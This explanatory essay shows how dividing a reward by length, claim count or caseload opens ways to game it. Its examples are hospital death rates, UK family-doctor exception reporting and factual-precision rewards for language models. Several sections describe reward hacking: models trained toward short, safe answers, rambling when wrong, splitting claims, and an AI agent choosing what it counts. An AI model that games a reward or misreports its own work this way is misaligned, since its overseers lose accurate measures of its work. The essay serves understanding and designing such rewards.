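# How dividing a reward by length, count or exposure creates new ways to game it

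## Why rewards and performance measures are divided by something

Health authorities judge hospitals by deaths per patient, and researchers judge language models, the programs behind chatbots, by the fraction of their claims that are correct. Both scores divide a count of the outcome that matters, deaths or correct claims, by a measure of how much the hospital or model did. A reward divided in this way is a normalized reward. Road-safety statistics, crime clearance rates and much of AI training use the same method.

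Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, ties part of its hospital payments to deaths within 30 days. Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) places these deaths in a group of clinical outcomes with a weight of 25%, for payments from October 2026 to September 2027. The guide expresses the targets as survival rates. For heart-attack patients, the threshold is 87.8% and the benchmark is 89.3%, a difference of about three deaths per 200 patients.

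For language models, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, cut an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the answer's factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9. Min and colleagues designed this score for evaluation, but it has since become a training target. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a reward whose first term is F ÷ (T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a reward of this type as a baseline.

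### What division repairs

Totals depend on size as well as quality. Suppose one hospital treats 1,000 patients in a year and loses 40, while another treats 10,000 and loses 300. The larger hospital has more than seven times as many deaths but a lower death rate, 3% against 4%. Totals can also mislead when answers differ in length. A model that writes 40 claims and gets 24 right has produced more correct claims than one that writes 10 and gets 9 right, but it has also made 16 errors instead of one. If the reward is the total number of correct claims, a model can easily raise its score by writing more.

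Division removes the effect of size only if the numerator grows in proportion to the denominator when quality is equal. A hospital with ten times the patients of another, and equally good care, should have ten times the deaths. That fails if large hospitals also take the hardest cases, and they then look worse because of the patients they accept. Factual precision also requires the assumption, stated by Min and colleagues, that every atomic fact has the same weight, so a politician's election as president counts as much as the colour of the politician's house.

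Dividing also hides how large the original total was. Nine correct claims out of ten and ninety out of a hundred both score 0.9, though a reader who asked for a full biography would not find the two answers equally useful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this loss of information as a general property of scoring. A scorer compresses many behaviours into one number, and usefulness can drop while the number stays high.

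The choice of denominator can affect a hospital's measured death rate more than anything the hospital does. In 1863 Florence Nightingale, the nursing reformer, published a table that gave 24 London hospitals a mortality of 90.84%. Iezzoni (1996), in *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings*, traces the figure to the statistician William Farr, who had divided all the deaths in 1861 by the number of patients present on a single day, 8 April. Dividing by all the year's patients gave about 10%. A London surgeon showed that Farr's method gave one hospital a death rate of 130%.

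Farr had a reasonable defence. The usual calculation ignores time, even though a hospital where patients stay 39 days on average has longer to record a death than one where they stay 27. Neither figure was false, but one measured deaths per occupied bed and the other deaths per patient, and the trouble was that readers mistook the first for the second.

Even when the period is fixed, a rate depends on the unit used as the denominator. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* includes 41,876 patients who entered hospital exactly twice, of whom 2,868 died. These deaths give a mortality rate of 6.8% per patient or 3.4% per admission.

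### How a score acts on a model

A hospital manager reads a score and decides what to do about it, whereas training uses a language model's score to change its behaviour directly.

A *reward* is a numerical score for an action or a response. A *policy* is the rule that training adjusts; for a language model, it gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces responses, each response receives a reward, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the responses with higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random and gradually learns a sensible rule.

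Nobody can write a reward formula for much of what people want from a chatbot. So developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices. The reward model gives any response a single score. Usually, the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Preference optimization* is training that makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, either through a reward model or directly from the pairs. People often prefer longer answers, which is one reason some of these methods divide by length.

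A response's *advantage* is how much better it scored than a baseline, usually the average score of other responses to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a request for a biography are scored by factual precision, the share of their claims that are supported. The long one makes 20 claims, 18 of them supported, and scores 0.9. The short one makes 5 claims, all supported, and scores 1. Compared with each other, the short answer has an advantage of +0.1 and the long one −0.1, so training makes answers like the short one more likely, even though the long one has 13 more supported claims.

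### What counts as gaming

Whether the short answer was better depends on what the designer wanted, and the reward is only a stand-in for that. Researchers call the stand-in the proxy reward and the designer's real objective the true reward, which often nobody can observe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example from automated driving. A designer who wants traffic to flow might reward the mean speed of vehicles, and the trained vehicles might then block the highway's on-ramps, which keeps the mean high while other drivers wait to get on.

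Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (one point to zero) but is worth less to the owner (one point to two). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it still leaves out the kitchen.

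Factual precision fails this test for any designer who cares about completeness. The five-claim biography and the twenty-claim biography are themselves a reversed pair.

The definition is strict, however. Skalse and colleagues proved that if any policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a reversed pair exists unless the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle. The proof applies to rewards that add up over steps, which a hospital's yearly ratio does not, though the definition still makes sense for it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not determine whether the policy that training produces does good or harm.

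*Gaming*, or reward hacking, occurs when the measured score goes up while what the designer wanted stays the same or gets worse. The mere possibility of this is not gaming. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising proxy and falling quality as the characteristic sign, but also allows for exploits that raise the proxy and leave quality unchanged. Neither kind requires intent. In the biography example, the algorithm only moved probability towards the higher ratio.

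*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the scoring rule is flawed, and the agent defeats the rule's purpose while following it. In the second, the agent exploits a bug or a gap in its environment. Gaming a denominator usually belongs in the first group. The claims in the short biography are real and the division is correct, so better security would not help, and the designer has to change what earns the reward.

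A ratio can be gamed through its numerator alone. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective, which lowers the number of offers without changing the number of applications. A denominator can also change without any gaming. *Mortality trends and causes of death in a South African hospital complex* reports that deaths hardly changed between 2018–2019 and 2020–2021, from 1,853 to 1,846, but the death rate rose from 3.2% to 5.1% because admissions fell from 58,148 to 35,956 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

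### Who sets the denominator?

For any normalized reward, this is the question to ask first. There are four answers.

The designer can fix the denominator in advance. *FactCorrector* (2026) pairs factual precision with a measure of recall, which divides the number of supported claims by a chosen number K and is capped at 1. A model can reduce its claim count by writing less, but this doesn't change K. However, somebody has to choose K well. If K is 50 and three facts would answer the question, the model can still raise its recall score by adding up to 47 more supported claims.

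An outsider may measure the divisor. *Regional inequalities in heart failure hospitalisation and in-hospital mortality in Spain (2016–2022)* divides hospital stays by a region's adult population, which no hospital can do much to change. A comparable divisor for a language model would be the number of facts that a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its ideal measure of helpfulness as the share of those facts that an answer covers, but nobody can observe the full set, so training has to use a substitute.

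The party being scored may also be the one that reports the count. A British government report of 1863, quoted by Iezzoni, found that most hospitals counted patients who arrived dead among their deaths, that many did not, and that some also left out anyone who died within 24 hours. A hospital could therefore change its recorded deaths by changing its counting rule, with no change in what happened to its patients. An AI agent that reports how many attempts a task took can likewise change the count by choosing what to include.

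The scored party's own behaviour may also determine the divisor. In Nightingale's day, many provincial hospitals refused the dying and patients with tuberculosis or fevers, while city hospitals took everyone, so even an honest clerk at a provincial hospital would have recorded a flattering ratio. Language models are usually in this situation because they write the claims that are counted. Min and colleagues also average only over the prompts that the model answers, so a refusal removes a whole answer from the score. They warn that a model that abstains too often or states fewer facts may score higher.

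Which safeguards work depends on whether the scored party reports the denominator or produces it. An audit can catch a false count, but it finds nothing wrong with an accurate count of something the scored party has changed. Reported and produced denominators are both *controllable denominators*, meaning that the scored party's actions can change them.

Real measures often mix the types. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) divides a hospital trust's actual deaths by the number expected from average figures for England, given its patients' characteristics. An outsider does the calculation, but the hospitals supply the records that describe those patients. In the American programme, hospitals get 30 days to review the calculations and request corrections before the results count, according to *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program*, a page from CMS, the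 agency that runs Medicare.

The denominators in common use fall into seven kinds:

- eligible cases, such as the patients or clients who count towards a rate;
- claims, or the questions a model attempts;
- exposure, the time, distance or population over which events could have occurred;
- steps in a chain of reasoning;
- tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model writes;
- spread, the amount by which scores in a group differ from one another;
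- expected outcomes, the number of events that a statistical model predicts.

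## The arithmetic of a denominator that the scored party can change

Write a normalized reward as R = N/D, where N is the numerator, D is the denominator and D is positive. Suppose the scored party adds one more unit of work, such as a patient or a claim, which contributes n to the numerator and a positive amount d to the denominator. The score goes up when

(N + n)/(D + d) > N/D

Multiplying both sides by D(D + d) gives ND + nD > ND + Nd. The ND cancels, and dividing by Dd leaves

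n/d > N/D

Adding a unit therefore raises the score exactly when the unit's own ratio is above the current ratio. The same steps show that removing a unit raises the score exactly when its ratio is below the current one, as long as something remains in the denominator. For scores where lower is better, such as death rates, the conditions for improving the score are reversed.

Whether the unit was worth doing does not affect the score. The table shows how different changes alter the score of a party with 6 successes in 10 cases.

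| Change | Score | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6/10 = 0.600 | 6 |
| Turn one failure into a success | 7/10 = 0.700 | 7 |
| Add one sure success | 7/11 = 0.636 | 7 |
| Drop one failure | 6/9 = 0.667 | 6 |
| Drop two failures | 6/8 = 0.750 | 6 |
| Add ten harder cases, of which five succeed | 11/20 = 0.550 | 11 |

Dropping two failures raises the score more than a real improvement does, and the party that takes on ten harder cases gets the lowest score despite having nearly twice the successes. Dropping one failure also raises the score more than adding a sure success here. With N successes in D cases, this holds whenever 2N > D − 1, or roughly whenever more than half of the cases succeed. At 4 successes in 10 cases, adding a success scores higher, at 5/11 = 0.455 compared with 4/9 = 0.444 for dropping a failure. Case for case, strong performers therefore gain more from dropping failures,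 while weak ones gain more from adding sure successes.

The rule also misleads people who are not gaming anything. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the MSN.com home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74% and displays of it by 200%, so its click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click, fell by 40%. The extra displays drew clicks at only about 37% of the old rate (74 divided by 200). Revenue went up and the experiment was a success, but a team whose bonus depended on the block's click-through rate would have had a reason to reverse the move.

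In another of their experiments, opening home page links in a new browser tab raised the page's average loading time by 8.32%. Visitors no longer needed the back button to return to the home page, so the number of page loads fell by 7.8%. The missing loads were mostly fast ones, because the back button had reloaded the page from the browser's memory.

Moving work between two groups can raise both groups' scores. Suppose one team succeeds in 90 cases out of 100 and another in 50 out of 100, and the stronger team gives the weaker one ten cases, seven of which succeed. The stronger team now has 83 out of 90 (0.922) and the weaker one 57 out of 110 (0.518). Both scores have risen, but the total is still 140 out of 200. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they entered.

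### Keeping only the best unit

A party that can freely choose its units can apply the removal rule repeatedly. Suppose an agency runs three courses, in which 9 of 10, 16 of 20 and 35 of 50 students pass. Its overall pass rate is 60/80 = 0.75. Closing the largest course raises the rate to 25/30 = 0.833, and then closing the middle one raises it to 9/10 = 0.9. This is the highest score the agency can get, but the number of passes has fallen from 60 to 9.

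The scored party cannot beat its best single course by mixing courses, because the overall ratio is an average of the separate ratios, weighted by each course's share of the denominator, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. *Fractional Programming* (Frenk and Schaible, 2004), a survey of methods for optimizing ratios, uses the general form of this fact, that the best ratio over all weighted mixes equals the best single ratio. When several units tie for the best ratio, the party can keep them all. With 6 successes in 10, for example, it can keep the six successes and drop the four failures for a perfect score.

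In practice, a restriction on the choice prevents this. *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems* (Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno, 1992) studies the problem in which each unit is either in or out and only some combinations are allowed. If the agency must teach at least 30 students, its best score is 0.833, from the two smaller courses. The minimum protects the middle course but not the 50 students in the largest.

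### When the numerator is negative

The derivation also holds when N is negative. Suppose a wrong answer earns −1 and the designer divides by length. The score is −0.01 at 100 tokens and −0.001, which is higher, at 1,000 tokens. The extra 900 tokens contribute zero, which is above the current negative ratio, so adding them raises the score. A correct answer worth +1 scores higher when it is shorter, so the reward encourages brevity when the model is right and rambling when it is wrong. This incentive appears in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to one prompt.

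Investors have argued for decades about this reversal in the Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's excess return (its return above that of a safe asset such as Treasury bills) by the volatility of that excess return. Suppose one fund has an excess return of −2% and a volatility of 10%, and another has −3% and 20%. Their ratios are −0.20 and −0.15, so the second fund ranks higher despite its lower return and higher volatility. Magiera (2010), in *Refining the Sharpe Ratio (Digest Summary)*, describes a fix that in effect multiplies by volatility instead of dividing by it when the excess return is negative, so that the first fund ranks higher.

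William Sharpe has defended the original ratio. An investor who puts half the money in the more volatile fund and half in Treasury bills has an excess return of −1.5% at a volatility of 10%, which is better than the calmer fund offers at the same risk. The defence works because investors can dilute a fund with a safe asset, but it does not apply to wrong answers, because spreading a mistake over 1,000 tokens does not make it smaller.

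### Counting the same work in different units

The scored party can also change a ratio by dividing the same work differently. Suppose an answer has four sentences, three correct and one wrong, and scores 3/4 = 0.75. If the party splits each correct sentence into three separate facts and leaves the wrong one whole, the same content scores 9/10 = 0.9.

In general, let S be the number of successes and F the number of failures. If each success splits into a pieces and each failure into b pieces, the score becomes

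aS/(aS + bF)

This is higher than S/(S + F) exactly when a is greater than b. Splitting successes and failures equally finely leaves the ratio unchanged. The party gains by splitting its successes or merging its failures, and a language model can do either through how it writes its sentences.

Sometimes the choice of unit changes only the denominator. For the patients who were admitted to hospital exactly twice, the death rate per admission was half the rate per patient. A hospital judged per admission could therefore lower its death rate by discharging patients and readmitting them.

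### The price hidden in a ratio

Dividing by D is closely related to subtracting a charge for it. A theorem from fractional programming, the branch of mathematics that optimizes ratios, makes the relation exact. Jagannathan proved the theorem in 1966, and Dinkelbach gave a simpler proof and a method of solution in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967). *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* (Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues, 1976) states that the maximum of N/D equals λ if and only if the maximum of N − λD is zero.

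Let λ be the best attainable ratio N/D. Every option then has N/D ≤ λ, and multiplying by the positive D gives N − λD ≤ 0, with equality only for options that reach the best ratio. So the options that maximize N/D are exactly those that maximize N − λD.

Of course, nobody knows λ before solving the problem. Dinkelbach's method starts with a guess and improves it:

| Option | N | D | N/D | N − 0.3D | N − 0.5D | N − 0.6D |
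|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 12 | 40 | 0.3 | 0 | −8 | −12 |

The search starts with option C, whose ratio is 0.3, so λ is 0.3. Option B then has the largest value of N − λD, so λ becomes B's ratio, 0.5. With that λ, option A has the largest value, so λ becomes A's ratio, 0.6. The largest value is now zero, so A has the highest ratio.

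The same equivalence applies when an agent learns a policy. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) considers agents that maximize total expected reward divided by total expected cost. The policies that maximize this ratio are also the best for an ordinary reward that subtracts a fixed multiple of each action's cost from its reward.

λ is therefore a price per unit of D, measured in units of N. A designer who rewards N/D charges for D as surely as one who subtracts a penalty, but has handed over the setting of the price. It settles at the best ratio anyone can reach, which is the highest price at which any option still breaks even.

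Web companies use a similar substitution when they test a new version of a page against the old one. They replace the ratio N/D with N − cD, where c is the old version's ratio, as *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments* (2024) explains. The old version then scores zero on average, and the new one scores above zero exactly when its ratio is higher. Finding the best of all the options instead requires setting c to the best option's ratio. *Consistent Transformation of Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) proposed a transformation that preserves the direction of a ratio's change, and tested it on hundreds of experiments at a large search engine. Combined with an existing statistical adjustment, it raised the rate at which the experiments detected differences by up to 34%.

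### When the price is right

Suppose D in the table above is measured in minutes, and the party can repeat any option without limit. In 40 minutes, option A produces 24, option B 20 and option C 12. Choosing the highest ratio, option A, is right here because every minute saved goes back into work at the same rate. Frenk and Schaible's survey lists many such problems, including choosing the delivery round that earns the most profit per hour.

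If the task comes only once, the saved minutes may be worth much less. Suppose a minute is worth 0.2 to the designer. Then A is worth 4, B 6 and C 4, so B is best and maximizing the ratio selects the wrong option. Time does matter here, but the ratio weights it three times too heavily.

Accountants know this as the weakness of return on investment, which is profit divided by the capital a division uses. In ACCA's teaching article *Divisional performance management*, a manager's division earns 15.9% and a new project would earn 12%. The company's capital costs 10%, so the project would make money, but the manager turns it down because it would lower the division's average. Residual income fixes this by subtracting the cost of capital from profit. This is N − λD, and the company sets λ at 10%, so a project that earns 12% on £1 million would add £20,000 to the division's residual income.

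ACCA's *Performance measurement* also covers removing assets from the denominator. A manager may sell assets that earn 13%, which is more than their cost of capital, because the sale raises the division's average return. Residual income corrects this as well, but it brings back the problem that dividing by capital was meant to solve, since managers of large divisions generally show more residual income simply because of size.

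Some evidence suggests that managers respond to how much a performance measure charges them for capital. *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* examines firms that began paying managers based on residual income. Firms that had based pay on return on investment showed the opposite pattern of investment from firms that had based it on earnings. This fits the arithmetic, because return on investment usually overcharges for capital, while earnings include no charge for shareholders' capital. The changes within each group were weaker and mixed, so the study gives the theory only moderate support.

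Developers of language models can directly set how much each token reduces the reward. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) describes a reward for correct answers with a fixed penalty, also written λ, on length. The model may collapse into very short, wrong answers if λ is too high, and may shorten its answers slowly or hardly at all if λ is too low. In *LACONIC* (2026), the designer instead chooses an average number of tokens per response, and training adjusts λ to keep the model within that budget. Because the limit applies to the average, hard problems can still take more tokens than easy ones. Both methods require a person to decide how much reward a token is worth, a decision the designer can skip when using a ratio.

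### When the denominator is part of the good

The deduction for each unit of the denominator D is harder to defend when D counts something the designer wants. Suppose the easiest patients at a hospital survive 99% of the time. A hospital maximizing its survival rate would behave as though 0.99 were subtracted from its count of survivors for each patient it admitted. A patient with an 80% chance of survival would then count as 0.80 − 0.99 = −0.19, so the hospital would do better to turn that patient away, even if the patient's chance at any other hospital were only 50%.

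For factual precision the result is starker. If a model can give at least one answer in which every claim is supported, the best attainable ratio is 1. Maximizing supported claims divided by all claims is then the same as maximizing

supported claims − 1 × all claims = −(unsupported claims)

When every claim in a response is supported, factual precision is at its maximum, regardless of how many claims there are. From there, an error lowers the score, but adding true information doesn't raise it. An accurate sentence therefore scores the same as an accurate page, and the sentence is safer because a page offers more chances for error.

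Small changes to the formula can alter this. Suppose the reward is F ÷ (T + 1), the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. The five-claim biography then scores 5/6 = 0.833 and the twenty-claim biography with two errors scores 18/21 = 0.857, so the longer one now wins. Because the score is always below 1, every further supported claim raises it, though by less each time. This weakens the incentive to stop early but creates an incentive to pad.

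### Averaging the ratios or dividing the totals

Most scores cover many cases, which can be combined in two ways. The *ratio of sums* divides the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators. The *mean of ratios* averages the ratios of the individual cases.

Take two answers, one with 1 correct claim out of 2 and one with 9 out of 18. Both methods give 0.5. Now correct one more claim:

| Where the extra correct claim goes | Ratio of sums | Mean of ratios |
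|---|---|---|
| Short answer (2/2 and 9/18) | 11/20 = 0.550 | 0.750 |
| Long answer (1/2 and 10/18) | 11/20 = 0.550 | 0.528 |

The ratio of sums gives every claim the same value, but the mean of ratios makes a claim in the short answer worth nine times as much as one in the long answer. A party that can choose how many claims go in each answer could exploit this by placing one correct claim alone in one answer and the other 19 claims, 9 of them correct, in a second. Its mean of ratios would be 0.737, even though only half its claims were correct.

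Reinforcement learning that rewards each response with its own ratio optimizes the mean of ratios. The implicit penalty for each unit added to the denominator then differs between prompts, because it depends on the best ratio available for each prompt.

The two methods can disagree about which of two parties is better. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) notes that researchers at the search company Yandex found them giving results in different directions. Dmitriev and colleagues prefer the mean of ratios for web experiments. This method gives each user equal weight, so a few very active users cannot dominate, and its final denominator is the number of users, which the experimenters control.

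The fullest argument comes from the study of citations, where research institutes divide the citations a paper receives by the number expected for its field. *Towards a new crown indicator* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2010) compares two hypothetical research groups, each with 100 papers in each of two subfields. The expected number of citations per paper is 10 in subfield X and 20 in subfield Y. Group A receives 1,000 citations in X and 4,000 in Y, while group B receives 2,200 and 2,400. Group A leads 1.67 to 1.53 on the ratio of sums (total citations divided by total expected citations), but group B leads 1.70 to 1.50 on the mean of ratios (the average of each paper's own ratio).

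The ratio of sums gives subfield Y twice the weight because its papers attract more citations. If actual and expected citations in Y both fall by three quarters, neither group's performance in either subfield changes, and neither does the mean of ratios, but the ratio of sums now puts B ahead, 1.87 to 1.33. In another example, a faculty can buy equipment for its chemists or its physicists. Buying it for the physicists raises the ratio of sums more because their field has more citations, even though the chemists would improve more relative to their field.

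Waltman and colleagues also show that padding can reverse a ranking under the ratio of sums. Suppose one group has a single paper with 3 citations against 1 expected, and another has a single paper with 12 against 6. Their ratios are 3 and 2. If each group adds an uncited paper from a field where 2 citations are expected, the ratios become 3/3 = 1 and 12/8 = 1.5. The first group's ratio falls much further because its denominator was smaller. They prove that the mean of ratios is the only measure of average performance that never reverses the order of equally large sets of papers in this way and that equals average citations divided by expected citations within a single field.

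The mean of ratios is sensitive to very recent papers. A paper published a few months ago may have an expected citation count close to zero, so one or two citations give it an enormous ratio. The method is also wrong for some questions. Waltman and colleagues point out that the European Union's income per head should not be calculated by averaging the countries' figures, because a person in a small country would get far more weight than one in a large country. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) found that researchers seem to have come round to the mean of ratios, though Moed and Vinkler still argued for the ratio of sums. The choice should depend on whether the designer wants each case to count equally or each unit within the cases.

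### Five moves and when they pay

The table below shows when each way of changing the denominator raises the score. The conditions for excluding and padding apply when the score is a ratio of sums. If the score is a mean of ratios, adding a whole case raises it when that case's ratio is above the mean, whatever the case's size.

| Move | What the party does | When it pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
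| Exclude | Leaves a unit out | The unit's own ratio is below the current ratio | 6/10 → 6/9 |
| Pad | Adds an easy unit | The unit's own ratio is above the current ratio | 6/10 → 7/11 |
| Re-cut | Divides the same work differently | Successes split into more pieces than failures do | 3/4 → 9/10 |
| Spread a penalty | Enlarges the denominator and leaves the numerator alone | The numerator is negative | −1/100 → −1/1,000 |
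| Raise the expected value | Makes its cases look harder on paper | The numerator counts bad outcomes, and the expected number rises by a larger percentage than the actual number | 50 deaths against 50 expected (1.00) → 50 against 60 (0.83, where lower is better) |

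## Eligible cases as the denominator in health care and public services

In 2004 the United Kingdom began paying family doctors partly by ratio. About 25% of their income came to depend on a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, and about half of the scheme's money was attached to clinical ratios, such as the share of heart-disease patients whose blood pressure was under control. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, write the ratio as

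achievement = N ÷ (P − E)

N is the number of patients who met the target, P is the number the practice reports as having the condition, and E is the number it removes as unsuitable. The practice supplies all three. Removing a patient is called *exception reporting*, and the rules allow it on nine grounds, including terminal illness, an allergy to the drug, refusal of treatment and failure to attend after three invitations.

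Payment rises in a straight line between two thresholds. In the scheme's early years, the lower one was 25% for every indicator, and the upper one ranged from 50% to 90%. A practice earns nothing on an indicator if it is below the lower threshold, and nothing extra for treating more patients once it is above the upper one.

The blood-pressure indicator for heart disease was worth up to 19 points and had an upper threshold of 70%. An average practice had about 240 patients with heart disease. If 144 of them (60%) have controlled blood pressure, the practice can reach 70% by bringing another 24 under control, or by excepting 35 of the 96 whose blood pressure is not controlled (144/205 = 0.702). At the 2005/6 price of £124.60 a point, either would earn the practice about £526 extra.

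Exceptions also help the practice because they remove only failures. If an excepted patient meets the target, the scheme's software still counts a success (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2012, *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*). American quality measures likewise remove an excepted case only if it has not met the numerator criteria, according to the official definition in the eCQI Resource Center's *Denominator exception*.

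Removing a failure from the denominator cannot lower the ratio, so a practice that knew which patients were failures could not lose money by excepting some of them, even at random. If it had to choose its exceptions before knowing the results, it would sometimes remove a success.

### Did doctors game their exceptions?

In the first national figures, practices excluded a median of 5.3% of patients. Doran, Fullwood and colleagues (2008), who reported this in *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians*, saw little evidence of widespread gaming. However, Roland (2015), in *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?*, notes that 1% of practices initially excluded more than 15% of their patients.

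Those outliers may matter more than the median suggests. In an earlier paper on the scheme's first year, Doran and others found that the exception rate was the strongest predictor of a practice's reported achievement. But proper exceptions raise reported achievement just as improper ones do, so the correlation can't be used to tell them apart.

Gravelle and colleagues looked for a sharper test. A low average rate can hide gaming if most practices have nothing to gain from it, and most did not. In 2005/6 Scottish practices were above the upper threshold in 91.8% of cases, where more exceptions would have earned them nothing. The incentives differ on the two sides of that threshold:

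| Change by the practice | Effect on pay between the thresholds | Effect on pay above the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Treats more patients | Rises | None |
| Reports more exceptions | Rises | None |
| Reports fewer patients with the condition | Rises | Falls |

The last row reflects a second adjustment, which makes each point worth more to a practice that reports more patients with the condition. A practice that has already secured its full points therefore gains by adding names to the register, while one short of the threshold gains more by leaving them off to keep its denominator small.

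Gravelle and colleagues used records from 916 Scottish practices. They compared exceptions in 2005/6 between practices that had been above the upper threshold for an indicator the year before and practices that had been below it. A comparison within a single year would be misleading because exceptions help a practice exceed the threshold. The price of a point also rose from £70 to £124.60 between the two years, so missing a threshold cost a practice much more.

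Where practices had missed the threshold in 2004/5, they excepted 8.55% of patients in 2005/6. Gravelle and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 7.25% if those practices had been above it. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller excess, 0.87% of patients.) The pattern appeared in 60 of the 65 indicators and was statistically significant in 36. As predicted, practices that had been above the thresholds also reported 3.5% more disease, after adjusting for their patients' age and sex.

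The evidence is better for exceptions than for disease registers. When Gravelle and colleagues compared different indicators within each practice, both effects roughly halved. The effect on exceptions remained clear, but the effect on reported disease could then have been due to chance.

Even the result on exceptions has a partly innocent explanation. In *Exception reporting in the quality and outcomes framework*, Campbell, Hannon and Lester interviewed 66 doctors, nurses, managers and other staff in 27 practices. One doctor said that after checking the figures for high blood pressure and finding that the practice had already met its targets, he or she did not bother to identify patients on maximum treatment, whom the practice could have excluded under the rules. If many practices did this, those above the threshold recorded too few exceptions, and the gap of 1.3 percentage points overstates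 how many patients the others wrongly excluded.

The rest of the interview evidence is mixed. No practice had a written policy on exceptions. Most staff called their exception rates low and said that each exception had to be defensible, partly because the local health authority might check. But most also said they paid more attention to exceptions towards the end of the payment year, and some then reviewed the patients who were keeping the practice from reaching a target. Two people admitted to occasional improper exceptions, and one manager said that other practices had "milked it". Campbell and colleagues relied on people's accounts of their own conduct, so the admissions are probably more credible than the denials.

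National data on the reasons for exceptions were available by 2008/9. Doran and colleagues examined 8,229 English practices and could identify reasons for 37 of the 62 clinical indicators. Logistical reasons accounted for 40.6% of these exceptions, nearly all for patients who had recently joined the practice or been diagnosed, whom the software removes automatically. Another 30.1% were for patients who refused a check or a treatment. Practices therefore have less discretion than the total number of exceptions suggests, though they still decide how hard to press a reluctant patient.

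Exceptions, both proper and improper, added about £30.8 million to the cost of the scheme that year, or £3,834 for an average practice. Missing the maximum payment for an indicator in the previous year was again the strongest predictor of a high exception rate. Doran and colleagues accept that this could be gaming, but also suggest that some practices record legitimate exceptions more thoroughly than others.

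Later changes to the targets are a cleaner test because the payer, rather than the practices, made them. Roland reports that when the scheme raised its target for flu vaccination, exceptions for that indicator rose by 0.26% overall, and by 0.5% in practices that had started the year further from the target. In a local scheme with higher targets for cardiovascular care, practices met them largely by excepting more patients.

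The evidence points to modest gaming by practices that stood to gain, but not to the large-scale removal of patients from denominators that some had feared. The formula alone would lead one to expect much more, since any practice could have scored 100% by excepting every patient who missed the target. Professional ethics, the threat of an audit and thresholds that most practices could reach honestly seem to have kept the exception rate down.

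### What exceptions protect against

Roland, who helped to develop exception reporting, argues that a doctor should not be trying rigorously to control the cholesterol of a diabetic patient who is dying of lung cancer. Without exceptions, the doctor would lose money by not doing so. Doctors would also have a financial reason to press patients who decline care. Doran and colleagues count more than 100,000 people with asthma who declined a review in a single year.

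Even when a scheme allows no exceptions, doctors may still be able to shrink the denominator by removing patients from the practice's list. This was the only way to shrink it under earlier British schemes for cervical screening and childhood vaccination, which had no exceptions. Gravelle and colleagues found few documented cases of such removals, and suggest that the harm to the patient deterred doctors. In California, however, some practices in a pay-for-performance scheme forced out patients who would not comply.

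*Gaming and Effort in Performance Pay* studies how American dialysis clinics responded when Medicare attached penalties to their quality scores. Some care improved where a poor score on that specific measure would have cost the clinic money, but the study also finds that clinics strategically dropped patients. Dropping a patient removes them from the denominator, as an exception on a form does, but it is much harsher because a dialysis patient who loses a clinic has to find another one quickly.

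It is still unclear whether exceptions have been good for the patients who receive them. Patients whom doctors excepted on clinical grounds were 37% more likely to die in the following year than comparable patients, and those who had refused treatment were 20% more likely. Roland thinks doctors and patients may have sensibly given up on blood-pressure targets near the end of life, or some of these patients may have missed care that would have helped them. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a 2025 review of earlier reviews, describes excepted patients as slightly older, poorer and more likely to have several illnesses. Standard targets fit these patients worst, and they are also the patients a practice would most like to exclude from its ratio.

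### When executives' pay depended on the ratio

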